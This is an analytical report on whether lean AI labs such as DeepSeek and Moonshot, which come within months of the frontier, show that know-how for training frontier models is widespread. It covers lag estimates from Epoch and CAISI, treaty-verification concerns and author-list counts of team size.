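# Small teams that reach near-frontier AI models, and what they show about who knows how to train them

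## The claim that few people can train frontier models

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest any developer has reached at a given date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have built most of the recent ones, with thousands of staff and computing budgets in the billions of dollars. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies with a few hundred staff each, have released models only months behind the best public ones. Such developers are lean labs, with far smaller teams and usually far smaller computing budgets than the leaders.

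People in the industry often say that a few hundred people, or at most a thousand, know how to train a frontier model. Small labs that have come close to the frontier seem to be counterexamples, but that depends on where their staff learned the work, what they borrowed from the leading labs, and how many similar labs tried and failed. The answer affects some proposals for international limits on AI, which assume that there are few enough experts to monitor.

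### How developers build a large model

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, which sets most of them, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, books and computer code. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after every batch to improve the predictions. The pretrained model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer makes it a better one by training it further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high score.

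Much of the research happens before the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Researchers try a change to the design or the data on a small model, and if it helps, they try it on a larger one. Ideas that do well in small experiments often scale poorly, according to practitioners cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a survey of ways to police a halt on AI research. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model's whole development, including these trial runs, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run, though its evidence comes from models of 2020 to 2022 and is a weak guide to current practice.

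The work runs on specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), with thousands of them working on one model. The unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which means one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the largest training runs of that time at about 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule of thumb gives the figure for any pretraining run:

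training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

To process one token, the chips do 2 operations for each parameter in use, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more per parameter.

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Part of such a model consists of many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. A model with 600 billion parameters might use 40 billion for any one token. Pretraining it on 15 trillion tokens would then take 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If every parameter were active, the same run would take fifteen times as much compute.

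Developers usually state the computing time for a run in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and its utilization, the share of that peak it reaches in practice, is 40%. The run above then needs 2.5 million GPU-hours, which 2,000 chips would finish in about seven and a half weeks. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost $5 million. DeepSeek's much-quoted figure of under $6 million was calculated in this way. Skill can replace some of the chips, since engineers who raised utilization from 40% to 50% would cut the bill by a fifth.

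DeepSeek and Moonshot publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Outsiders can therefore test and build on the models, but they cannot learn from the parameters what data the developers used or which earlier experiments failed.

### Where the numbers come from

The figure of fewer than 1,000 researchers comes from The Verge's interview *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (20 December 2024). Naveen Rao, then vice president of AI at the data company Databricks, was explaining why pay had risen so high. The interviewer asked whether fewer than 1,000 researchers were able to build a new frontier model, and Rao answered "Yeah" without offering a count of his own. He said the number of people who can build and run the computing infrastructure was growing, but finding a top researcher was "like looking for LeBron James".

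Rao also said that Meta had started years after OpenAI and basically caught up, and that Elon Musk's xAI had caught up extremely fast. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that very few people can train frontier models, unless both companies hired from the same small group. Rao's explanation was that models had more or less stopped improving, but that has not proved true in the two years since.

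A lower figure comes from *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (Heath, 2025), an interview with David Luan for The Verge's podcast Decoder, dated 21 August 2025. Luan ran Amazon's AGI lab (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities) and had earlier led research and engineering at OpenAI. Heath asked how many people could conceive and carry out the whole training of a frontier model. In the transcript, Luan put the number of people he would trust with a giant sum's worth of compute at "probably sub-150". He was judging competence, not counting the people who have access to such compute. He added another 500 or so who would be extremely valuable on a team led by such people. Heath then suggested a total below 1,000, and Luan agreed that it was probably less. Because an interviewer from The Verge supplied the round number on both occasions, the two answers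 support each other less than they seem to.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a much higher figure two weeks before Luan, in a CNBC interview on 8 August 2025 that was also released as a podcast (*The Sam Altman Interview 8/8/25*, 2025). Fortune reported the exchange the next day (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). Altman thought that companies could find "many thousands of people", and that tens or hundreds of thousands in the world were probably capable of "this kind of work", meaning discovering the remaining ideas on the way to superintelligence. He was estimating how many people have the ability, whether or not they have ever trained a large model.

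All of these figures could be right at once. There might be 150 people with long experience of leading such projects, several hundred strong contributors around them, and 100,000 who could learn. The important question would then be how long the learning takes. Luan said in his interview that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years before, and had reached the frontier by working hard on the right problems with the right people. He found it "really counterintuitive" that so few people know how to do work that can be learned in a few years.

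None of the speakers described a method, and each had a stake in the question. Rao and Luan hired such researchers and were defending the researchers' pay. Altman was losing staff to Meta, which by his account offered signing bonuses of $100 million, so he had reason to play down the value of what he called "a few shiny names". The belief that such researchers are scarce has lasted. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* still described a small group who command extraordinary pay and move between closely connected labs.

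### Money, chips and know-how

People who say that only a handful of organizations can train a frontier model may simply mean that only a handful can pay for it. Cottier and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI made the best-documented case for this. They found that the cost of the final training run for the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They projected that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, which only the largest companies and governments could afford.

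Control of chips is a separate matter, because a company could afford a training run and still have no cluster to do it on. In the same study, using the hardware for GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million, counting energy and the value the hardware lost during the run, while buying that hardware outright cost about $800 million. Money isn't always enough to get chips either, since the United States controls exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*).

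Know-how is what people must know to turn money and chips into a model. Some of it is explicit, and anyone can read it in papers and published code. The rest is tacit. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper, takes the idea of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Michael Polanyi and defines it as skill and insight that people find hard to put into words. People acquire it by working beside someone more experienced, and they usually need some of it to understand written instructions.

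Tacit knowledge is likely to matter in model training, because a paper can state which settings worked but will rarely explain how the team noticed, three weeks into a run, that something was going wrong, or why it dropped one promising idea and kept another. As Luan describes it, pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and making the model run fast all shape a single set of parameters, so a choice at one stage disrupts the others in ways that are hard to predict. He also told Heath that a frontier lab's real job is to build a "factory" that keeps turning out better models. Running such a factory takes more knowledge than repeating one published recipe.

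People can know how to train frontier models and still lack the resources to do it. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) described celebrated researchers who had left large companies and raised billions of dollars, but were still at a disadvantage because they lacked computing power, data and the ability to bear long losses. Nobody doubted their expertise. The distinction between money and know-how also matters for lean labs. A cheap model is evidence against the claim that few organizations have enough money to train one, but it is evidence about know-how only if we also know who built it and where they learned to.

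### Why treaty verifiers care about know-how

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would want to check on each other, partly by getting information from people. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the policy institute RAND, describe three ways to do this: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. All three rely on the fact that large groups struggle to keep secrets. So far the groups have been large. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, excluding those at Microsoft, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. A project that needed only thirty people would be much harder to expose, and Wasil and colleagues name keeping the organization small as a way to evade whistleblowers.

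If few people know how to train frontier models, verifiers could also work from a list of names. Scher argues that the rarity of frontier skills limits how many people inspectors must watch, as long as humans rather than AI systems drive the research. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), puts the critical group in the hundreds. Watching chips cannot fully replace such a list. By a count that Scher cites, developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But if the know-how has spread widely, the list becomes too long to use, and a government could staff a secret project with people who were never on it.

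### The argument from lean labs

The case against scarcity needs five premises:

1. The lean labs' models were near the frontier.
2. Their teams and budgets were small.
3. Their staff had not learned the craft in a leading lab.
4. Their success did not depend on the leaders' work.
5. The cases are typical and not lucky exceptions.

If all five hold, many groups outside the leading labs know how to train frontier models or could soon learn.

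A team's claim to be near the frontier would be weaker if its model came long after the leading ones, or if its high scores on familiar benchmarks disappeared on new tests. The second could well happen in a field where, as Luan complained, "people are just studying for the exam". Leading labs also have unreleased models, so a lag measured against public models understates the distance to the best internal ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that "frontier" sometimes means the most capable models of the day and sometimes means any model above a fixed level of danger. A small lab that is a year behind the leaders is not at the frontier in the first sense, but its model may still exceed a danger threshold set by a treaty.

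Claims that a team was small are hard to check. Evidence against them would include engineers on loan from a parent company, contributors missing from the published list, or a budget that covers the final run but leaves out experiments and salaries. The omitted costs can be large. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of four well-known models. But even a proven small team would not refute Luan, who believes both that very few people know how to do the work and that "tiny teams with lots of compute" are the right way to do it. He would predict a lab of 150 people with a dozen of those experts among them. Team size is therefore mainly evidence about how many people a secret project would need, and the dispute over whether expertise is scarce depends on the remaining premises.

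Career histories can show where a lab's staff learned to train models. If the people who led the training had worked at OpenAI or Google, they brought the know-how with them, and verifiers could still follow it by tracking former employees. A few such people might be enough. Luan thinks that newcomers from physics or quantitative finance become useful very fast if a couple of their colleagues have already learned the lessons of earlier training attempts. One or two veterans on a team of beginners would therefore seriously weaken the premise, even if almost all the staff were home-grown. If there were no veterans, the low estimates would be hard to defend, since five labs with thirty experienced, home-grown people each would double Luan's 150.

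No lab is strictly independent, since every lab builds on the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A more useful question is whether the lean labs relied on anything that a secret project could not also get. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, would be important evidence of dependence, because it requires a stronger model that someone else has built. So would a record of always arriving second, which would suggest that these labs can quickly reach a capability once another lab has shown it is possible, but would leave open whether they could have found the way first. For a treaty, the damage to the argument would be limited, because a secret project that wanted only to reproduce an existing capability could still use published methods and downloaded models after a halt.

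Typicality is the hardest of the five to establish, because successful labs release models and failed ones tend to go quiet. Evidence against it would be a list of labs that tried to reach the frontier with comparable chips, money and freedom to hire, and fell well short. Timing could also explain a success. Luan says that each change in the training recipe gives newcomers an opening, because the incumbents' refinements of the old recipe lose much of their value. In his account, DeepSeek surprised the world by going straight to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If the lean labs' successes cluster around such changes, they show only that outsiders can catch up at certain moments, not that any competent group could do so whenever it chose.

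## How many months behind the frontier the lean labs are

The main models that DeepSeek and Moonshot released in the past eighteen months usually matched the level the best public models had reached about seven months earlier. The first premise, that the lean labs' models were near the frontier, is therefore true only if half a year or so counts as near. Published estimates of the gap range from a few weeks to nine months, mostly because they use different tests and different ways of converting scores into months.

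### From test scores to months

No single test can track AI progress for several years, because the best models get nearly everything right on an old test and older models get nearly everything wrong on a new one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging all models by one fixed set of benchmarks for this reason. Evaluators instead combine many benchmarks into an index. The two that matter most here are Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* and the scale used by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre.

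Both rest on item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had answered different questions. The method estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In CAISI's version the students are AI models and the questions are individual benchmark tasks:

probability that the model solves the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI fits θ and δ to the results of which models solved which tasks, then reports capability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 13, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

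Epoch uses a model's overall score on each benchmark, and gives every benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope describes how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. Epoch's scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

To measure a lag, the evaluator finds when the leaders passed the lagging model's score. The leaders' best score rises in jumps, so the lagging score nearly always falls between two of their releases. Counting from the release just above gives a shorter lag than counting from the one just below. The evaluator can also draw a line through the leaders' scores and use the date when it crossed the lagging score. CAISI does this, while Epoch uses the actual releases.

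The measured lag also depends on the date chosen. It is smallest on the day the lagging lab releases a model, then grows by a day every day until the lab's next release. Epoch averages over all days, so its figures include the time between releases.

### What Epoch and CAISI found

For each day from 2023 to about the end of 2025, Epoch AI measured how long ago the best American model had been no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and never fell below four months.

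Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), between 1 January and 28 May 2026. This figure cannot be compared directly with the seven-month lag for Chinese models, because open-weight models are a different group and Epoch used a looser rule for deciding when one model had caught up with another. In an earlier study of open-weight models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch found a lag of three months, so on that comparison the gap grew slightly.

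CAISI (2026) tested a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5.

The "Chinese" and "open-weight" groups both include models from very large companies such as Alibaba, so neither group isolates the lean labs. The table covers only DeepSeek and Moonshot, using the scores Epoch AI had on file on 1 September 2026. For each of their models, it shows the latest frontier model that scored lower and the first that scored higher, and counts the months from each.

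| Model | Release | Score | Frontier models just below and just above | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, o1 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 140.6 | o1-mini, o1 | 6.8–10.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 6.7–7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 7.5–8.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro, GPT-5 | 5.7–7.6 |
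| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0–6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | o3-pro, GPT-5 | 8.5–10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex | 6.2–8.0 |

Most of these scores could be off by about two points in either direction, which equals nearly two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, so small differences between rows mean little. Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, seems to have moved closer to the frontier over the year. DeepSeek shows no clear trend. DeepSeek's R1, which followed OpenAI's first reasoning models by only a few months, was still the closest either lab had come as of August 2026.

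### Why 8 points can be four months or seven

Epoch's result for 2026 seems to conflict with its own trend. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points should equal about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). OpenAI took longer than that, 8.5 months, to make a similar gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

The lower figure is mainly due to Epoch's rule for deciding when a model has caught up. To estimate the uncertainty in its index, Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older frontier model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of these resamples. A model can pass this test even if it is probably the weaker of the two. When Epoch required the open-weight model's central score to be higher than the frontier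 model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

On 1 March 2026, the best open-weight model in the data Epoch used was Kimi K2.5, at 148.2, and the best closed model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 156.6. The gap of 8.4 points equals 7.2 months on the trend. By central scores, the leaders had passed K2.5 with GPT-5 (150.0) on 7 August 2025, which gives a lag of 6.8 months. But GPT-5's lead is small compared with the uncertainty in both scores. If K2.5 beat GPT-5 and the almost identical GPT-5 Pro in 5% of the redraws, the count would start only when Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November, and the lag would be 3.4 months.

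The remaining difference between six months and seven is about what one would expect, because the frontier advances in uneven jumps and a trend line smooths them out. Four months is best read as the low end of what the data allow, and six or seven as the central estimate. Even six or seven may be too low. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder towards the public ones.

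### Objections to CAISI's eight months

DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old at the time. Some of CAISI's results agree. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 92% for Opus 4.6, and 90% against 91% on a test of graduate-level science. The eight-month lag comes mostly from three other benchmarks:

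| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

The result arguably depends on the choice and weighting of tests. CAISI gives each of the five areas equal weight, so its one hacking benchmark counts for as much as three mathematics benchmarks together. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only part of the test. CAISI's own PortBench is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it tests software engineering fairly.

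In CAISI's defence, it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing any results. Mathematics tests on which every model scores above 90% cannot separate strong models, so harder tests naturally decide the ranking. Keeping a benchmark private also prevents developers from training on the answers.

CAISI's tests may also have understated what V4 Pro can do. CAISI ran the software and hacking tests with a simple standard agent (a program that lets the model use tools and work in steps) and a cap on tokens, which could lower the score of a model that needs more tokens or a different set-up. However, it applied the same limits to every model and used the settings that DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science test, but this offers limited reassurance because that test needs no agent and the lag comes largely from tests that do.

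CAISI's neutrality is also open to question. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and the government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The V4 Pro evaluation is more measured and includes results favorable to DeepSeek, such as V4 Pro costing less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

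Eight months seems about right for V4 Pro, mainly because Epoch, a private institute that uses a different mix of tests, also places it just below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 8.5 months earlier. But the figure doesn't apply to lean labs in general, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released the same week as V4 Pro, scored higher than it on Epoch's index.

A more basic problem is that both indexes describe each model by one number, as if it were equally good at everything. V4 Pro was close to the frontier in mathematics and far from it in hacking, and the next big release from a lean lab was even more uneven.

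### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model to date. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* put it level with models that had defined the American frontier "just weeks ago". Its evidence was two rankings by the evaluator Arena, in which K3 beat every American model in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) and beat Claude Opus 4.8 in general text. But Moonshot itself said that K3's overall performance still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

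The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, applied the same calculation to two indexes. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the frontier on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. Fitted trend lines gave gaps of 2.9 and 6.1 months, respectively. Epoch later gave K3 a slightly higher score, which is still between those of the same two frontier models.

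The two indexes disagree because they measure different things. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index by weight, and K3 is strong at both. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks has a similar slant, with twelve vision tests, twelve agent tests and eight coding tests, but nothing on hacking or biology and no serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

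thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, another blogger's early assessment, put the model at least four months behind, with six as the median guess. It also cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind, even after allowing for some advantages it had over older models. If that is right, post-training had closed some of the distance.

K3 did much worse when Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested its hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The second gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and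 asked them to turn each flaw into a working attack. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The agencies called these results preliminary. K3's hosting limited them to a few tests, and their overall hacking score for K3 is based only on the browser test. They compared K3 with the American models that are best at hacking, with those models' safeguards switched off. The simulated network had no defenders. Still, a gap of 20 to zero is too large to be explained by noise.

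However, a wide gap in scores can reflect a short lag if the leaders have improved quickly. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports UK AISI's analysis of earlier open-weight models on 70 tests of narrow hacking skills. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long series of steps. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at hacking. These lags are only a little longer than K3's lag in general capability.

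The weakness at long, practical tasks dates back to at least late 2025, when CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking. The model was within a point of GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge (89.3% against 89.8%) but far behind on a set of hacking challenges (40% against 73.5%). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as one possible cause, since American models refuse many hacking requests and so leave little to copy.

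The most believable estimate is that K3 is four to six months behind the frontier. The claim that it is only weeks behind holds for front-end coding and a few other skills that people can judge quickly, but those skills are a poor guide to its other abilities. For a treaty that bans capabilities above a fixed level, the average lag may matter less than what the model can do at its best. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before.

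### Later releases

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that the open-weight lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously, because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. A 93-day lag would be Moonshot's shortest yet, but K3's lag varied about fourfold depending on the index, so a single measurement of its successor cannot establish that the gap is closing.

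The gap also widens between releases. When K3 came out, it was about five points below Claude Fable 5, then the best public model on Epoch's index. By late October, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 166, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first, above them (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That left K3 at least about nine points below the best public models, slightly more than the average open-weight gap in early 2026.

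Some observers expect the lags to grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a forecast that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months would be a return to DeepSeek's lag in April 2026.

### Public and internal frontiers

These figures leave out the internal frontier, which includes models that the leading labs' staff use before the public does. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its employees had access to a version from 24 February, according to company documentation cited by scaling01. By scaling01's estimate, the model would score about 161 on Epoch's index. The best public model in late February scored 156, so Anthropic may have been about five points ahead of the public frontier, or four months at the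 usual pace. K3, at 157, was still below that estimate in July, nearly five months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

Lean labs also finish their models some time before releasing them, so the lag measured from release dates should be corrected by the difference between their delay and the frontier labs' delay. The true lag is probably longer than the measured one. American labs do more safety testing before release, which scaling01 thinks could add a month, while thezvi says DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it was at all viable.

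A correction of a month or two assumes that the leaders eventually release their best models. Epoch AI notes that they don't always do so, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. When K3 came out, scaling01 thought OpenAI and Anthropic were most likely holding back their most capable models because it was unclear whether they could legally release models with such strong hacking and weapons-related capabilities. Outsiders have no scores for such models, so they can't tell how many months these would add to the gap.

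If the leaders stopped releasing their best work, Moonshot or DeepSeek could catch up with the public frontier within a year by learning only what the leaders had known long before. Their lag behind the public frontier would then be a poor measure of how much of the leaders' know-how they had. Treaty verifiers could still use it to estimate how soon a capability the leaders had released would appear in a small lab.

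## Counting a lab's team from public traces

DeepSeek credited 150 researchers and engineers on V3, the model from which it built R1, and probably had about 300 staff when it released V4 in April 2026. The company was small compared with OpenAI and Google, which employ thousands, but the difference is much smaller if one counts only the people who worked on a particular model. DeepSeek does not publish its headcount, so both comparisons depend on estimates from author lists, hiring notices and other public traces.

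### Which people to count

News reports usually give a lab's total staff. Epoch AI, which collects such figures for 11 AI companies, tries to count full-time permanent employees and leaves out part-time data contractors. For a company like Google, it counts only the main AI division. Epoch warns that this figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's, because many OpenAI employees do support work that other parts of Google would handle for its AI division.

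A lab's technical staff are its researchers and engineers. Some of them keep a chatbot running and have no part in training. The core team, the people who design and run a model's training, is smaller than the technical staff. A count of everyone a lab has ever credited can be larger than its staff on any one day because it includes people who have left.

None of these counts include outside workers. Annotators, who write and grade example answers for post-training, may work for a contractor. A lab that rents its chips also relies on the cloud company's technicians. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder Liang Wenfeng. DeepSeek's headcount would omit an engineer on the fund's payroll who helped with the computing cluster. These people matter to a treaty verifier as much as employees do, because any of them could reveal a secret project.

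### What DeepSeek's author lists show

DeepSeek's papers name nearly everyone who helped, including annotators and business staff. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) counted the names on the company's first five main papers to study the authors' education and careers. Their counts are also the best public evidence on team size.

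| Paper | Date | Authors | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 86 | None for authors; 53 other contributors listed separately |
| V2 | May 2024 | 156 | 105 research and engineering, 31 data annotation, 18 business and compliance, 2 in two categories |
| Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 39 | 4 core contributors, 35 other contributors |
| V3 | December 2024 | 197 | 148 research and engineering, 30 data annotation, 17 business and compliance, 2 in two categories |
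| R1 | January 2025 | 194 | 18 core contributors, 176 other contributors |

V3's author list puts two people in two categories. Both did research and engineering, and counting them there brings that group to 150. Asterisks mark ten of the 150 as having left by the time the paper came out. If the 187 remaining authors across all categories were employees, DeepSeek had at least that many people at the end of 2024. Some may have been interns or visiting students, whom the list does not distinguish from permanent staff.

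A longer author list does not always mean a bigger team. The number of authors more than doubled between the first paper and V3, from 86 to 197. But the first paper also thanked 53 people in annotation, business, compliance and design without listing them as authors, and 40 of them became authors of later papers. If all 53 are included in the first count, the total rose 42%, from 139 to 197. V2 and V3 used the same categories, so their technical groups can be compared directly. That group grew from 107 to 150 people in seven months.

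Even a simple count leaves some doubt. The author lists in the R1 paper and its preprint server entry differ on nine people. Zegart and Johnston give the combined total as 200 in one place and 201 in another, while their list of the nine implies 199. An error of one or two people doesn't matter for a lab this size, but it would for a project with 20 people.

None of the lists identifies the core team. The 18 core contributors to R1 are the closest match, but R1 started from the finished V3, so they may not include the people who ran V3's pretraining. Zegart and Johnston identify a "Key Team" of 31 people who were authors of all five papers. Membership depends on how long people stayed and how often DeepSeek credited them, so someone who joined in mid-2024 to lead the V3 run could not belong to it.

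Author counts on papers about single techniques are another clue to the team's size. According to the reference list of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on its V4 model, the paper on a new way of connecting a network's layers had 20 authors, DeepSeek's second mathematics model had nine, and a library of fast matrix-multiplication code had five. Together with the 18 on R1, these numbers suggest a core team of a few dozen people, but the groups overlap and the estimate is rough.

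In June 2026 the same two researchers published an update through the Hoover Institution, adding the papers on V3.2 and V4. The pool of authors had grown from 223 to 356. The total counts everyone credited over more than two years, so it should be larger than the staff at any one time, unless DeepSeek left many employees uncredited.

The update also reports a Key Team of 31 people who appear on all seven papers, the same size as before. They cannot be the same 31 people, because Fuli Luo, a member of the original group, is marked as having left in the V3 paper and is not listed in V4. Anyone on all seven papers must also be on the first five, so at most 30 of the original group can qualify. The researchers may have redefined the group, since the update gives its earlier median citation count as roughly 700, while the 2025 study gave 501. About 30 long-serving authors is still a reasonable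 estimate.

### Estimating the people the lists miss

Capture-recapture is a method that biologists use to count animals they cannot see all at once. They catch and mark n₁ fish from a lake, release them, and later catch n₂ fish, of which m carry a mark. If the second catch is typical of the lake, the marked share of the catch should equal the marked share of the whole population:

m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

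Here N is the unknown population. With author lists, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of names on two papers, and m is the number of people on both.

V3 has 197 authors and R1 has 194. All five papers together have 223 different authors, so at least 197 + 194 − 223 = 168 people are on both lists, and at most 194 are. The formula therefore gives a population between 197 × 194 / 194 = 197 and 197 × 194 / 168 ≈ 227.

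A version of the statistician Anne Chao's method uses all five papers to estimate how many people are missing from every author list. If there were many such people, we would expect many others to appear on just one list. The estimated number missing is at least f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of people who appear once and f₂ the number who appear twice. In Zegart and Johnston's data, f₁ is 22 and f₂ is 55, which gives 22² / (2 × 55), or about four people.

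The method estimated that about four people were missing, but at least 13 were. The first paper thanked 53 contributors, and 13 of them are not listed as authors on any of the five papers.

The method fails mainly because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to appear on a list. A senior researcher is almost certain to be on every paper, while an office manager or a contractor may have no chance of being on any, in which case the method cannot detect them. It also assumes that being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other. But R1 came out a month after V3 and was built on it, so DeepSeek credited most of the same people. Both problems make m too large and N too small.

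Name matching can cause errors in either direction. DeepSeek lists some authors by initials, such as Y.Q. Wang and H. Zhang. If a later paper spells out the full name, a careless reader will count one person as two, which lowers m and raises N. Counting two people with the same name as one has the opposite effect.

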